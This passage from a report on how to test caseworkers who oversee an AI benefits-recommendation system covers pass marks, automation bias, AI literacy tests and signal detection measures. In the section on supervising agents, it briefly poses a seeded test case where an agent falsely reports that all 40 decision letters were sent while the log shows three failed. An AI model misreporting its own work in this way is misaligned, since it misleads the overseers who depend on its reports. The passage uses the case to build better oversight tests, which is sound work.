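- the systematized concept, which is an explicit definition that ties the term to things someone can observe
- the measurement instruments, such as test items, instructions and scoring rules
- the measurements, which are the resulting scores.

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two well-known benchmarks of stereotyping in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, relied on crowdworkers who had only a broad definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to use their own ideas about, for example, whether a true generalisation can be a stereotype. Human factors has the same problem. Hora de Carvalho (2024), in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications*, criticises an earlier framework for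 listing trust in automation and situation awareness as things to measure without giving a reliable way to measure them.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. It can fail at every step from the concept to the score, as the agency's two clauses show.

### "Correctly interpret the output"

Suppose the agency's screen shows the word "refuse", a confidence of 92% and the three facts that most influenced the result. Interpreting this could mean knowing what the 92% refers to, understanding the three facts, or realising what the output leaves out. A statistician and a claimants' adviser would probably emphasise different meanings. Wallach and colleagues want people to debate the definition at this stage, because outsiders can debate a definition more easily than a scoring procedure.

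The agency might settle on this definition: given an output and its file, the caseworker can state what the AI recommends, how often recommendations with that confidence level turn out to be right, which facts the recommendation rests on, and which relevant facts it omits. A narrower definition, such as being able to explain the confidence figure, would be inadequate because a caseworker could meet it without noticing that the AI had overlooked a disability.

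The instrument could consist of 20 outputs shown on the normal screen, each with its file and four questions, plus an answer key that two senior caseworkers draw up independently. If the agency instead used a multiple-choice quiz about the training slides, the definition would still be sound, but the quiz would measure memory of the slides.

Even a good instrument can produce misleading scores if the sample is unrepresentative. If the agency picks 20 tidy files, or tests only volunteers, the results won't apply to ordinary caseworkers who have to decipher handwritten letters. The sample should cover the range of files and staff that the agency wants to draw conclusions about.

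The agency then has to compare the scores with other evidence, such as whether caseworkers who score well have fewer decisions overturned on appeal and whether supervisors who watch them work reach similar conclusions. If the scores mostly track reading speed, the test is measuring reading instead of the skill the requirement describes. The agency should also look for side effects, such as caseworkers spending so long explaining outputs that they rush the check itself. A test that is valid in one setting may not be valid in another, so an office with a different screen should repeat these comparisons and checks.

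### "Remain aware of automation bias"

Read literally, this clause requires only that a caseworker know automation bias exists, which a single question could test. But the stated aim of oversight in Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks, and awareness alone does not do that. The agency could therefore define the ability as still deciding cases on the evidence after the system has made many correct recommendations in a row. A lawyer might object that the clause does not require this much. The agency should record its choice and reasons so that others can dispute them.

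A caseworker may accept a wrong recommendation because of automation bias or because they don't know the rule. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, so more than half had other causes.

To tell these apart, the agency needs a comparison without the AI. Suppose a caseworker decides 18 of 20 files correctly unaided, but only 14 of 20 similar files when the AI's recommendation is wrong. The drop of 20 percentage points suggests that the recommendations are misleading the caseworker. A colleague who gets 14 right both with and without the AI shows no sign of automation bias and needs training in the rules. With only 20 files per condition, either result could partly be luck.

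The two criteria might then read as follows, with thresholds that are only placeholders until the agency can justify them:

| | "Correctly interpret the output" | "Remain aware of automation bias" |
|---|---|---|
| Observable behaviour | States what the output recommends, how reliable it is, what it rests on and what it omits | Decides about as well with a wrong recommendation as with none |
| Measure | Share of outputs with all four answers right | Drop in correct decisions between unaided files and similar files with a wrong recommendation |
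| Test conditions | Normal screen and reference material, with a time limit | Normal pace, late in the day, with known wrong recommendations hidden among ordinary files |
| Threshold | 18 out of 20 | No more than 10 percentage points |

A signed form stating "I have been informed that people tend to rely too much on AI" measures neither ability, though many organisations would be tempted to use one instead. It contains no output to interpret, so it can't show whether someone interprets outputs correctly. For automation bias, it shows that the agency briefed someone on a certain date, but not whether they still remember the briefing or work any differently. Almost everyone will sign, so the caseworker who catches three of six errors will get the same score as the one who catches five. The form is still worth keeping as a record of the briefing. The Mondaq article distinguishes a stated control,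 the mechanism that makes it work, and the evidence that it worked, and the signature is evidence only about the briefing.

### Checklists and empirical tests

The signed form is an extreme case among the ways to check whether a requirement is met. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe options ranging from checklists to empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that there is a stop button, or that the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs". An empirical test measures whether overseers who work with the system for a while notice bad outputs and override them correctly.

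Checklists are cheap, and auditors know how to use them. Their main drawback is false reassurance, since an organisation can tick every box even if its oversight doesn't work. Checklists can also grow without end, because there is always another skill or working condition to add. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, arrives at 165 requirements for that field alone, even though they were meant to be practical for designers.

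Empirical tests provide direct evidence but need people who know how to run studies. The results may not apply in another setting, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests when the software or the staff change. Testing also takes operators away from their work. If the agency tested 50 caseworkers for half a day each, it would lose 25 working days, enough time to handle 3,000 files.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives unclear results. This would save money, but it would miss the worst cases. A checklist item about awareness gives a clear result, since the signature is either there or not, so it would never trigger a test. It seems better to choose the method by what the item is about. A checklist is enough when an inspector can settle the matter by looking at an object or a document, and the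 answer doesn't depend on what operators do. It may also be enough when the errors at stake are minor and easy to reverse. Otherwise the agency should run an empirical test.

Under this rule, an inspector can check that an override button exists, but the agency has to test whether caseworkers use it when they should. Some items require both inspection and testing. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) has assessors confirm that a human operator can take control at any time during operation. An assessor can inspect the control, but someone has to try it under realistic conditions to support the claim that it works "at any time".

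Checklists can also help in writing the criteria. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes the question of whether overseers are "adequately trained" to recognise risks, and almost any employer will answer yes. Its question about what level of AI literacy overseers need is more useful, because the employer has to name a level to answer it.

The agency should fix its thresholds before it sees any results. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and organisations can justify in hindsight whatever they did as the best possible option.

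### Weighted totals and separate gates

Once the agency has several scores for each caseworker, it has to combine them into a decision. It could add them up, perhaps with weights, and set one pass mark for the total, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. To prevent that, it could instead require every caseworker to pass each criterion separately.

Suppose the agency scores three abilities out of 100. The first rule requires an average of at least 80, and the second requires at least 75 on each ability.

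| Illustrative score | Caseworker A | Caseworker B |
|---|---|---|
| Interprets outputs correctly | 96 | 78 |
| Rejects wrong recommendations | 50 | 76 |
| Accepts right recommendations | 98 | 77 |
| Average | 81.3 | 77 |
| Average of at least 80 | Pass | Fail |
| Every score at least 75 | Fail | Pass |

Caseworker A explains recommendations very well but accepts half of the wrong ones. The explanations don't help the claimants whose files contain those errors, so the agency should prefer B. The gates also prevent anyone from passing by rejecting every recommendation, which would score 100 on the wrong ones and zero on the right ones.

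*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, proposes gates for similar reasons. For example, a good knowledge score should not offset giving an AI tool permission to change files during a task that only requires reading them. But Verí found no studies that compare gates with weighted totals for workplace decisions, so for now the case for gates rests on reasoning about what the job requires. Verí wants researchers to examine how many people each rule would wrongly pass or fail.

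Adding gates also fails more competent people. If each gate wrongly fails a competent caseworker 5% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, three gates wrongly fail 14% of competent caseworkers and ten gates fail 40%. Averaging works well when several scores measure the same ability, because the random errors partly cancel out. So the agency could average a caseworker's results across many files within one ability, and keep gates for the few abilities where strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. Retesting people who narrowly miss a gate would also help.

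### Deriving a threshold from tolerable harm

A pass mark of 75 is still arbitrary unless the agency can explain why 70 would be too low. Annett multiplies probability by cost to decide when to stop an analysis, and the same calculation can justify a pass mark.

Suppose two of the six wrong recommendations a day are refusals and four are grants. A wrong refusal costs the claimant €600 on average before someone corrects it, and a wrong grant leaves the claimant with a debt of €150. If the caseworker accepted everything, the harm would come to 2 × €600 + 4 × €150 = €1,800 a day. The agency decides that it can tolerate €360, or €3 per file. If caseworkers are equally good at spotting both errors, the share they have to catch is:

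1 − (tolerable harm ÷ harm without any checking) = 1 − (360 ÷ 1,800) = 80%

In practice, caseworkers may not be equally good at catching wrong refusals and wrong grants. A caseworker who catches four of the six errors leaves €300 of harm if those four are both refusals and two of the grants, but €1,200 if they are all four grants. The agency could instead set separate gates, such as 90% for wrong refusals and 60% for wrong grants, which also works out at €360.

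Arithmetic can't determine the €360 figure. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that there is no ground truth for what is "safe enough". The agency could start from the harm its caseworkers caused before they had the AI, or from the number of mistakes its appeals process can correct in time. Annett recommends agreement among stakeholders such as designers, managers and operators. At a benefits agency, claimants should also have a say, since they bear most of the harm.

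If hardly any caseworker reaches 80%, the agency will be tempted to lower the mark to what its staff can manage, but the mark would then no longer limit the harm. The agency could instead cut the number of files per day, improve the screen or buy a better model. If the model were wrong in only 1% of cases and made the same mix of errors, the required catch rate would fall to zero, but the agency would still have a legal duty to assign competent people.

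Average cost can also obscure rare, severe errors. A 1% chance of losing €60,000 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of €600, but losing €60,000 could leave a claimant without a home. The agency should set a separate pass/fail gate for errors this severe, however rarely they occur.

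## Testing what operators know and setting a pass mark

The agency can work out a pass mark for catch rates from the harm it is willing to tolerate, but it can't do this for knowledge, because nobody can say how many wrong decisions follow from one wrong answer in an exam. Knowledge is still worth testing, since a written test is cheap and shows who needs training in the rules. The agency has to decide which evidence of knowledge to accept and where to put the pass mark.

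| Evidence | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, licence or years of experience | The person met an entry requirement or has done the job for that long | Whether they know anything about this AI system |
| Course completion | The person took the course and passed its quiz, if it had one | Whether they remember the content or can use it |
| Self-rating | The person feels this confident | Whether the confidence is justified |
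| Knowledge test | The person knew the answers on the day | Whether they apply them to a live file |
| Job-like scenario | The person can choose a sensible response to a problem that someone describes to them | Whether they would notice the problem themselves at normal pace |

None of these shows how an operator behaves when the AI is wrong, which needs a test with real errors in it.

### Credentials, experience and courses

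A degree is a weak predictor of how much someone knows about AI. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, gave 514 adults in Germany a multiple-choice test of AI knowledge. Graduates scored 31.0 on average and everyone else 26.9, but scores varied widely within both groups. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen non-graduate would outscore a randomly chosen graduate about 35% of the time. An agency that accepted only graduates would turn away many people who know more than some of those it hired.

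There is less evidence on experience. Age, only a rough proxy for years in a job, had almost no correlation with the test score (.01). In the mammography study, long experience only partly protected readers from wrong suggestions.

Course completion can also be a misleading measure of what operators know. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) describe a US Navy robotics training programme with six modules on using AI. Two cohorts of 13 trainees took a short quiz before and after each module. Their quiz scores rose clearly, but their scores on a general test of AI literacy did not rise significantly in either cohort.

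There are several possible reasons. The quizzes before and after each module were identical, so trainees may have remembered some of the questions. The general test also covered terminology that the course did not emphasise. The second cohort did worse on questions about handling data after the course than before. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. But an employer who saw only the quiz results would have been more impressed than the general test results justified.

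### Why self-ratings cannot replace tests

The cheapest method is to ask operators how well they understand AI, and for a long time most questionnaires did this. Verí cites a 2024 review that found 16 scales for AI literacy, of which 13 relied on self-rating. Verí's own review, from September 2026, covers 24 publications and sorts what they measure into four domains:

- knowledge and use, such as how language models work and what they are good for
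- epistemic oversight, which means checking whether the AI's claims have support
- reliance calibration, or how people divide the thinking between themselves and the AI
- operational control of tool-using agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own, for example by editing records.

Verí warns against treating these as steps on one scale, because someone may know a lot about AI and still misjudge when to rely on it. Questionnaires about trust can predict whether people intend to rely on a system, but not whether they should.

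Verí pooled three studies in which the same people rated themselves and took a test. The correlations between self-ratings and test scores were .21 among 120 people, .04 among 514 and .05 among 2,131. The pooled correlation was .055, with a 95% interval from -.047 to .156. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures rank people identically, and 0 that they have no linear relation.

Suppose the agency picks the half of its caseworkers who rate themselves highest. With a correlation of .055, about 52% of them would also be in the top half on the test, compared with 50% if the agency picked at random. At the upper end of the interval, the figure would be only 55%. (Both figures assume that scores follow a bell curve.) Using self-ratings in place of a test would therefore be almost the same as choosing at random. Imprecise measurement does not explain the weak correlation, because correcting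 for it in both measures raises the .04 that Markus and colleagues found only to .05.

The pooled result does not prove that self-rated and tested knowledge are unrelated, because its interval includes weak positive correlations as well as zero. A less cautious calculation gives an interval of .018 to .092, which excludes zero. All three studies came from one research programme, tested German-speaking adults and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire. The largest study carries 77% of the weight, and its figures are inconsistent. It reports a p-value of .11, but a correlation of .05 among 2,131 people should give about .02. Without that study, the interval runs from -.75 to .83, which includes strong correlations in both directions.

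A separate team, Zhang and Xiao (2026), found much the same pattern among teachers in *How to Assess AI Literacy*. Their self-rating and test covered the same four topics, so a mismatch in content is less likely to explain a low correlation. The correlations between the parts of the two measures were all positive but low, ranging from .07 to .24, according to Verí. Some teachers overestimated themselves, some underestimated themselves, and others were about right, so an employer couldn't correct self-ratings by lowering them all by the same amount.

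Some self-reports do predict performance. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire about critical thinking when using AI, with questions on verification and reflection. People who scored higher judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-powered tool. Asking about habits may work better than asking about ability. However, these people's jobs didn't depend on their scores, and a caseworker whose job does can easily claim to check everything.

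### The main knowledge tests

Three multiple-choice tests stand out in Verí's review. The reliability figures below are Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the share of score variation that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. The short form's figures come from Verí.

| Test | Questions | People tested | Reliability | Relation to other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLAT | 20 | 355 higher-education students | .80 | Modestly predicts performance on a task with a chatbot |
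| AICOS | 51 | 514 adults in Germany | .83 | Correlates .42 with a five-question IT quiz |
| AICOS-S | 12 | 2,131 German-speaking adults | .71 | Correlates .59 with another test of AI knowledge |

GLAT covers generative AI and has the best evidence that its scores predict what people do. In *GLAT*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) had 83 students with healthcare backgrounds interpret charts of nurses' teamwork, first alone and then with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT did 0.22 standard deviations better with the chatbot, after adjustment for their chart-reading skill, their unaided performance and their self-rating. Self-rated skill with ChatGPT did not significantly predict performance, and the estimate was slightly negative.

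Chart-reading skill was a somewhat stronger predictor than GLAT, at .32. This suggests that the agency should test knowledge of the entitlement rules at least as thoroughly as knowledge of AI. But GPT-4o is an old model, and the relative importance of the two kinds of knowledge may differ with a system that makes fewer or subtler mistakes.

AICOS has a broader sample, since many of the adults were employed, but weaker evidence that it is useful on the job. Participants took the IT quiz in the same session as AICOS, and Markus and colleagues based the quiz on computer science and data science exams. Doing well on such a quiz is quite different from supervising an AI system. Markus and colleagues also acknowledge that knowledge often correlates weakly with behaviour.

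The 12-question short form comes with population norms, which an employer could mistake for pass marks. The median score is 8, and scores of 4 and 11 mark off roughly the bottom and top 15%. A caseworker who scores 8 knows about as much as a typical German-speaking adult, which may not be enough to oversee benefits decisions. Verí found no evidence to support using these figures as workplace pass marks.

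Questions about AI also go out of date quickly. Bogart and colleagues found that an older test treated humans as better than AI at proving mathematical theorems and understanding irony, so up-to-date trainees could lose marks for correct answers. One GLAT question is whether a language model is unlikely to summarise the latest market trends accurately, and the answer now depends on whether the model can search the web. The agency should date each question and recheck it whenever the system changes.

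### Job-like scenarios

The Navy programme also tried questions closer to the job. In one, an AI model predicts landing gear failures, and the trainee learns that many of the engineers' reports used to check it contain only vague entries such as "mechanical issue". The trainee has to work out that inconsistent labels may stop the model from learning useful patterns, which someone could miss even if they can define "training data" perfectly.

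Bogart and colleagues compared the scenario test and their general literacy test with three practical tasks. Only ten people had completed everything.

| Practical task | Correlation with general test | Correlation with scenario test |
|---|---|---|
| Explain choices made when collecting images | .24 | .70 |
| Collect and organise a set of images | .51 | .39 |
| Select and label images to train a model | .43 | .61 |

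The scenario test looks better on two of the three tasks. According to the paper's text, the general test predicted the explanations better, but the paper's table shows the opposite. With only ten people, however, the 95% interval around .70 runs from about .13 to .92, and the one around .24 from about -.46 to .76. The researchers also first gave the scenario test as a competition task, and proposed it as a literacy test only after seeing how well it correlated. They need to repeat the comparison with new people before an employer relies on it.

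The idea still makes sense, because performance on a test that resembles the job is less likely to differ from performance on the job itself. Chernikova (2026), in *Scenario‐Based AI Literacy Scale (SAILS)*, takes a similar approach with vocational learners and reports evidence that operating AI tools and reflecting critically on them are distinct skills. If that holds for caseworkers, a scenario test should score the two skills separately.

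Scenarios don't test whether trainees can spot a problem on their own. In the landing gear question, trainees read that the reports are vague and have to say what follows. On the job, they would have to notice the vague reports among hundreds of ordinary ones.

### The gap for people who supervise agents

Most of these tests assume that the AI answers questions or makes recommendations, but operators increasingly supervise agents that carry out whole tasks. Verí, whose search ran to 17 August 2026, found no validated test of individuals that covers everything such a supervisor has to do:

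- give the agent only the permissions that the task needs
- notice when new information makes the approved plan wrong
- keep a version of the work that is known to be good, and decide whether to continue, narrow the task, go back, restart or escalate
- keep the review independent of the agent's own reasoning
- stop agents that work in parallel from interfering with each other
- check an agent's claim that it has finished against independent evidence
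- show which checks failed or did not run when closing the job.

Some instruments cover parts of this list. One set of measures tracks how teams of people and agents prepare, act and adjust in a game, but it scores the team as a whole, so it cannot show whether a particular supervisor is competent. The list is a proposal based partly on interviews with 17 software developers, and nobody has yet shown that its items form a single skill. Verí's search was targeted rather than exhaustive, so a suitable test may exist outside the 24 publications.

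Suppose the agency lets an agent send decision letters. In a test environment, the agent reports that it has sent all 40 letters, but the delivery log shows that three were not delivered. To pass, the caseworker has to open the log and deal with those three letters. Closing the job based on the agent's report alone is a fail. A multiple-choice question such as "Should you verify an agent's work?" would be nearly useless because everyone knows the right answer.

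Recording what the caseworker does also catches good results reached through bad practice. All 40 letters might arrive even though the caseworker gave the agent unnecessary permission to change payment details. Verí suggests collecting permission requests, changes of plan and verification steps for this reason. The agency would still have to show that people who do well in the test environment also supervise agents better at work.

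### How certification bodies build an exam

Certification bodies examine people and issue certificates that employers can rely on without repeating the exam. ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for these bodies, and ISO (2026) published its third edition in March 2026. The new edition defines competence as ISO 9000 does, but defines qualification separately, as "demonstrated education, training or work experience". IAS (2026), an accreditation body, allows 36 months to move to the new edition, so employers will probably see certificates issued under both editions for some years.

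The agency can borrow the standard's procedure to test its own staff, though it doesn't have to follow the standard. In the public draft of the third edition, ISO (2025) required a job analysis that identifies the tasks, the competence each one needs and the content of the exam. It also required different versions of an exam to be comparable in difficulty, and barred anyone who had trained or examined a candidate from deciding whether to certify them. That last rule would be useful at the agency, where trainers have an obvious reason to want their own trainees to pass.

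A job analysis leads to a test blueprint, which says how many questions each topic gets. Without one, exam writers tend to produce many questions on whatever is easy to ask about. Jin and colleagues started GLAT from a blueprint of 25 concepts in four areas. For illustration, the agency might plan a 40-question test like this:

| Topic | Questions | Reason for the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement rules | 16 | Needed on every file |
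| Typical errors of this AI system | 12 | Needed to know where to look |
| Meaning of the recommendation and confidence figure | 8 | Needed on every file, but less to learn |
| Override and referral | 4 | A short procedure |

A caseworker could get all four override questions wrong and still do well overall, so the agency may want a separate pass mark for that topic.

### Setting the pass mark with the Angoff method

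The draft's clauses on exams call for valid pass and fail decisions but don't prescribe how to set the pass mark. A common choice is the Angoff method, named after the psychometrician William Angoff. A panel of people who know the job imagines a candidate who is only just competent. Each panel member estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The estimates are averaged for each question, and the pass mark is the sum of those averages.

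Here are three judges' estimates for five of the agency's questions, all illustrative:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which income counts? | .90 | .80 | .85 | .85 |
| What does 92% confidence mean? | .70 | .60 | .80 | .70 |
| How does the AI treat one-off payments? | .60 | .50 | .70 | .60 |
| When must you refer a file? | .80 | .75 | .70 | .75 |
| What if a letter is newer than the recommendation? | .50 | .40 | .60 | .50 |
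| Total | 3.50 | 3.05 | 3.65 | 3.40 |

The borderline caseworker should get 3.4 of the five questions right, or 68%. If the other 35 questions average the same, the pass mark for the whole test is 27.2, so a caseworker needs 28.

The method makes the reasoning visible, so someone who thinks the pass mark is too low can point to the estimates they disagree with. But the result depends heavily on the judges. Judge B alone would have set the mark at 24.4 out of 40, and Judge C alone at 29.2. Panels often discuss their differences, look at how many people got each question right, and then estimate again. This usually brings the judges closer together, although it can also move the mark towards what the current staff know.

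The estimates are harder to make for a new AI system because nobody at the agency has seen how a borderline overseer handles it, whereas an experienced driving examiner can draw on hundreds of borderline drivers. The agency should treat its first pass mark as provisional and check later whether caseworkers who scored above it catch more of the AI's errors than those who scored below it. If they don't, the test may contain the wrong questions, which changing the pass mark won't fix.

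### Measurement error near the pass mark

A test score is partly luck. A caseworker may guess well, misread a question or happen to get the topics they know best. Their true score is the average they would get over many equivalent tests, and the standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a single score and that average:

standard error = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

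The AICOS short form has a reliability of .71, so chance accounts for 29% of the variance in its scores. The standard error is √0.29, or about .54 standard deviations. If scores on the agency's test have the same reliability and a standard deviation of five questions, the standard error is 2.7 questions. A caseworker who scores 28 could plausibly have a true score from 23 to 33.

Measurement error matters little for someone far from the pass mark, but a lot for someone close to it. The table shows the chance that someone whose true score is below the mark will pass, assuming errors follow a bell curve. Someone whose true score is the same distance above the mark has the same chance of failing.

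| True score below the mark | Reliability .71 | Reliability .83 | Reliability .90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 32% | 27% | 21% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 18% | 11% | 6% |
| 1 standard deviation | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |

A test misclassifies more people when more of them score near the pass mark. If the average caseworker scores right at the mark, a test with a reliability of .71 puts about 18% of people on the wrong side of it. Among 50 caseworkers, that is about nine people, roughly half of whom pass when they should fail. If nearly everyone scores far above the mark, the same test misclassifies few people.

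The agency can move the mark to make one kind of mistake rarer, but this makes the other more common. If it raises the mark by one standard error, someone whose true score is half a standard deviation below the original mark passes only 3% of the time instead of 18%, but someone half a standard deviation above it fails 53% of the time instead of 18%. The higher mark may be worthwhile if an incompetent overseer could do serious harm and people who fail can take more training. It is harder to justify if they lose their jobs.

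If the agency lets people who fail retake the test and counts their best score, some will pass by luck. Someone whose true score is half a standard deviation below the pass mark has a 32% chance of passing within two attempts and a 62% chance within five, even if they learn nothing in between. Online courses that allow unlimited attempts will eventually pass nearly everyone. A fairer rule is to give a second, equivalent test to everyone near the mark, including those who narrowly passed, and average the two scores. This cuts the standard error from .54 to .38 standard deviations.

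A longer test also helps. By the standard formula, going from 12 questions to about 44 would raise reliability from .71 to .90 if the new questions are as good as the old ones, but in practice they may not be. The formula predicts .91 for a 51-question version of the AICOS short form, but the actual 51-question AICOS reached only .83, although in a different sample.

Jin and colleagues report that GLAT is most precise for people somewhat below the average ability of the students who took it, and less precise for strong candidates. It is therefore better suited to finding people who need basic training than to selecting experts. An agency that wants a high pass mark needs enough hard questions to tell good candidates from very good ones.

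Finally, Cronbach's alpha is calculated from a single sitting, so it misses some sources of error. A caseworker might do worse after sleeping badly or with a stricter examiner. ISO defined reliability in its draft as consistency across times, places, versions of the exam and examiners. The agency can measure some of this error by retesting a group of caseworkers a few weeks later with an equivalent set of questions, and by having two examiners independently score the same scenario answers.

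## Measuring whether operators catch AI errors

A caseworker who knows the AI's typical errors may still accept one when it appears on the screen. To find out, the agency has to watch caseworkers handle outputs it knows are wrong. It will be tempted to rely instead on how often each person agrees with or overrides the AI, because its software already logs this.

### Why agreement and override rates mislead

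The same agreement rate can come from excellent or useless oversight. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them correct, and a person who follows seven of the ten. All ten final decisions are correct if the person rejects the three wrong recommendations, but only four are if they reject three correct ones. Rejecting three at random would make 58% of the decisions correct on average.

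With a better AI the range is narrower. A caseworker at the agency who agrees with 95% of recommendations gets between 90% and 100% of decisions right. At 90%, the caseworker has caught none of the AI's errors and makes 12 wrong decisions a day, compared with six if they had accepted every recommendation.

The agency can learn much only from extreme override rates. A caseworker who never overrides the AI catches no errors. One who overrides more than 12 of the day's 120 recommendations must end up with more errors than the AI would make alone, because at most six of those overrides can be right. That caseworker might still do more good than harm if the errors they catch are much more harmful than the ones they add.

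Final accuracy is more informative, but it can also hide what operators do. In another hypothetical example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right 70% of the time, and two kinds of explanation each raise final accuracy from 50% to 60%. Out of 100 recommendations, people who see the first kind reject all 30 wrong ones, but also 40 of the 70 right ones. People who see the second kind accept all 30 wrong ones and reject 10 right ones. An agency that compared only accuracy would think the two kinds equally good, although the second leaves claimants with no protection against the AI's errors.

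The agency therefore has to record how operators respond to wrong outputs separately from how they respond to right ones. Its ordinary records seldom show which outputs were wrong, so it needs either old files with an established answer or seeded errors, which are cases with a known wrong AI output placed among ordinary cases.

### Signal detection

Two counts give two rates:

H (catch rate) = wrong outputs rejected ÷ all wrong outputs

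F (false rejection rate) = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Neither rate means much alone, since anyone can reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting everything. Psychologists combine such rates using signal detection theory, a standard method for studying judgements from unclear evidence, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treating an AI error as the signal the overseer has to detect. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* uses it for a task similar to the caseworkers', in which people confirm or reject information that an AI has extracted.

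In this theory, every file gives the operator some amount of evidence that the AI is wrong. Wrong outputs give more of it on average, but there is overlap, because some right recommendations look odd and some wrong ones look perfectly normal. The operator rejects an output when the evidence passes a personal cutoff. Two numbers describe the result:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(.50) is 0, z(.75) is 0.674 and z(.10) is −1.282. Sensitivity, or d′, is how far apart wrong and right outputs look to the operator, in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the operator rejects wrong and right outputs equally often, which is no better than chance. The criterion, c, is the operator's cutoff for rejecting an output. Operators with a positive c want a lot of evidence before they reject anything, so they tend to accept,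 while those with a negative c tend to reject.

Suppose two caseworkers each review the same 200 files, of which the AI got 40 wrong. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected, out of 40 | 30 | 36 |
| Right outputs rejected, out of 160 | 16 | 64 |
| Catch rate, H | .75 | .90 |
| False rejection rate, F | .10 | .40 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.96 | 1.53 |
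| Criterion, c | 0.30 | −0.51 |

For operator A, d′ is 0.674 + 1.282 = 1.956, and c is −½ (0.674 − 1.282) = 0.304. Operator B is worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones but catches more errors by rejecting far more outputs overall. At these rates, on an ordinary day with six wrong recommendations and 114 right ones, B would reject about 51 files, about 46 of them by mistake. A would reject about 16 files, 11 of them by mistake.

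A fails the 80% gate that the agency derived from tolerable harm, and B passes. That verdict is correct for wrong recommendations, because A's good judgement doesn't help a claimant if the error still gets through. But d′ and c help the agency decide what to do next. If A lowered the cutoff just enough to catch 80%, the theory predicts that A's false rejection rate would rise only from 10% to 13%. If B raised the cutoff enough to reject only 13% of right outputs, B's catch rate would drop to 66%. So A probably needs to be told to reject more readily, while B needs to learn to recognise wrong recommendations.

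These predictions assume that the evidence from right and wrong outputs follows bell curves of equal width, and that people can move their cutoff without getting worse at the task. The agency should retest A after the instruction instead of relying on them. Forty wrong outputs are also too few to be sure that A and B differ in sensitivity. The 95% interval for the difference in d′ is about −0.3 to 1.2, so B might discriminate as well as A. The difference in c is much clearer, with an interval of about 0.4 to 1.2.

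### Mistakes to avoid when calculating d′ and c

The formulas break down when an operator catches every error or never rejects a right output, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of cases. An operator who catches all 40 errors then gets a rate of 40.5 ÷ 41, or .988, and a z of 2.25, while someone who catches five out of five gets .917 and 1.38. The agency therefore shouldn't compare perfect scores from tests of different lengths.

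Too few false rejections also make a test's results hard to interpret. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) discusses vigilance tests, in which people wait a long time for a rare signal. The share of signals that people detect can fall because their sensitivity drops or because their criterion shifts, and common tests produce too few false alarms for researchers to tell reliably which happened. At the agency, a test would have the same problem if all its correct recommendations were obviously correct, so some of them should look suspicious.

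The agency also has to decide how to count referrals. The study of AI teammates let people answer "not sure" and left those answers out of d′. If the agency did the same, a caseworker could improve their score by referring every difficult file. It seems fairer to count a referral as a rejection if it stops the letter from going out, and to report the number of referrals separately.

Studies also differ in what they call a hit. In this definition, a hit means rejecting an error, as it does in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a hit as accepting correct advice. This reverses the criterion, so a positive c in that paper describes someone who tends to reject advice.

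### What changes sensitivity and the criterion

A change to the screen can affect d′, c or both. *Beyond Accuracy* describes two possible effects of a long display of the AI's working steps. A convincing display could make errors harder to spot, which would lower d′. Or each additional step could give overseers another reason for doubt, so that they reject more work, whether or not it contains errors, and c falls. Better evidence on the screen might help with a lower d′, while general suspicion of long displays might need different instructions.

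*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found a shift of this kind in people. Its 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, some with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was similar across groups, but people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present. Their criterion (c) was 0.19 lower than in the group without AI, and 0.34 lower than in that group if the recommendation came with an explanation. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

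A hit in that experiment meant finding a theme, so the result doesn't show that recommendations make people miss AI errors. It does suggest the agency should test caseworkers on the screen they use at work, because a c measured on another screen may not carry over, even for experienced caseworkers.

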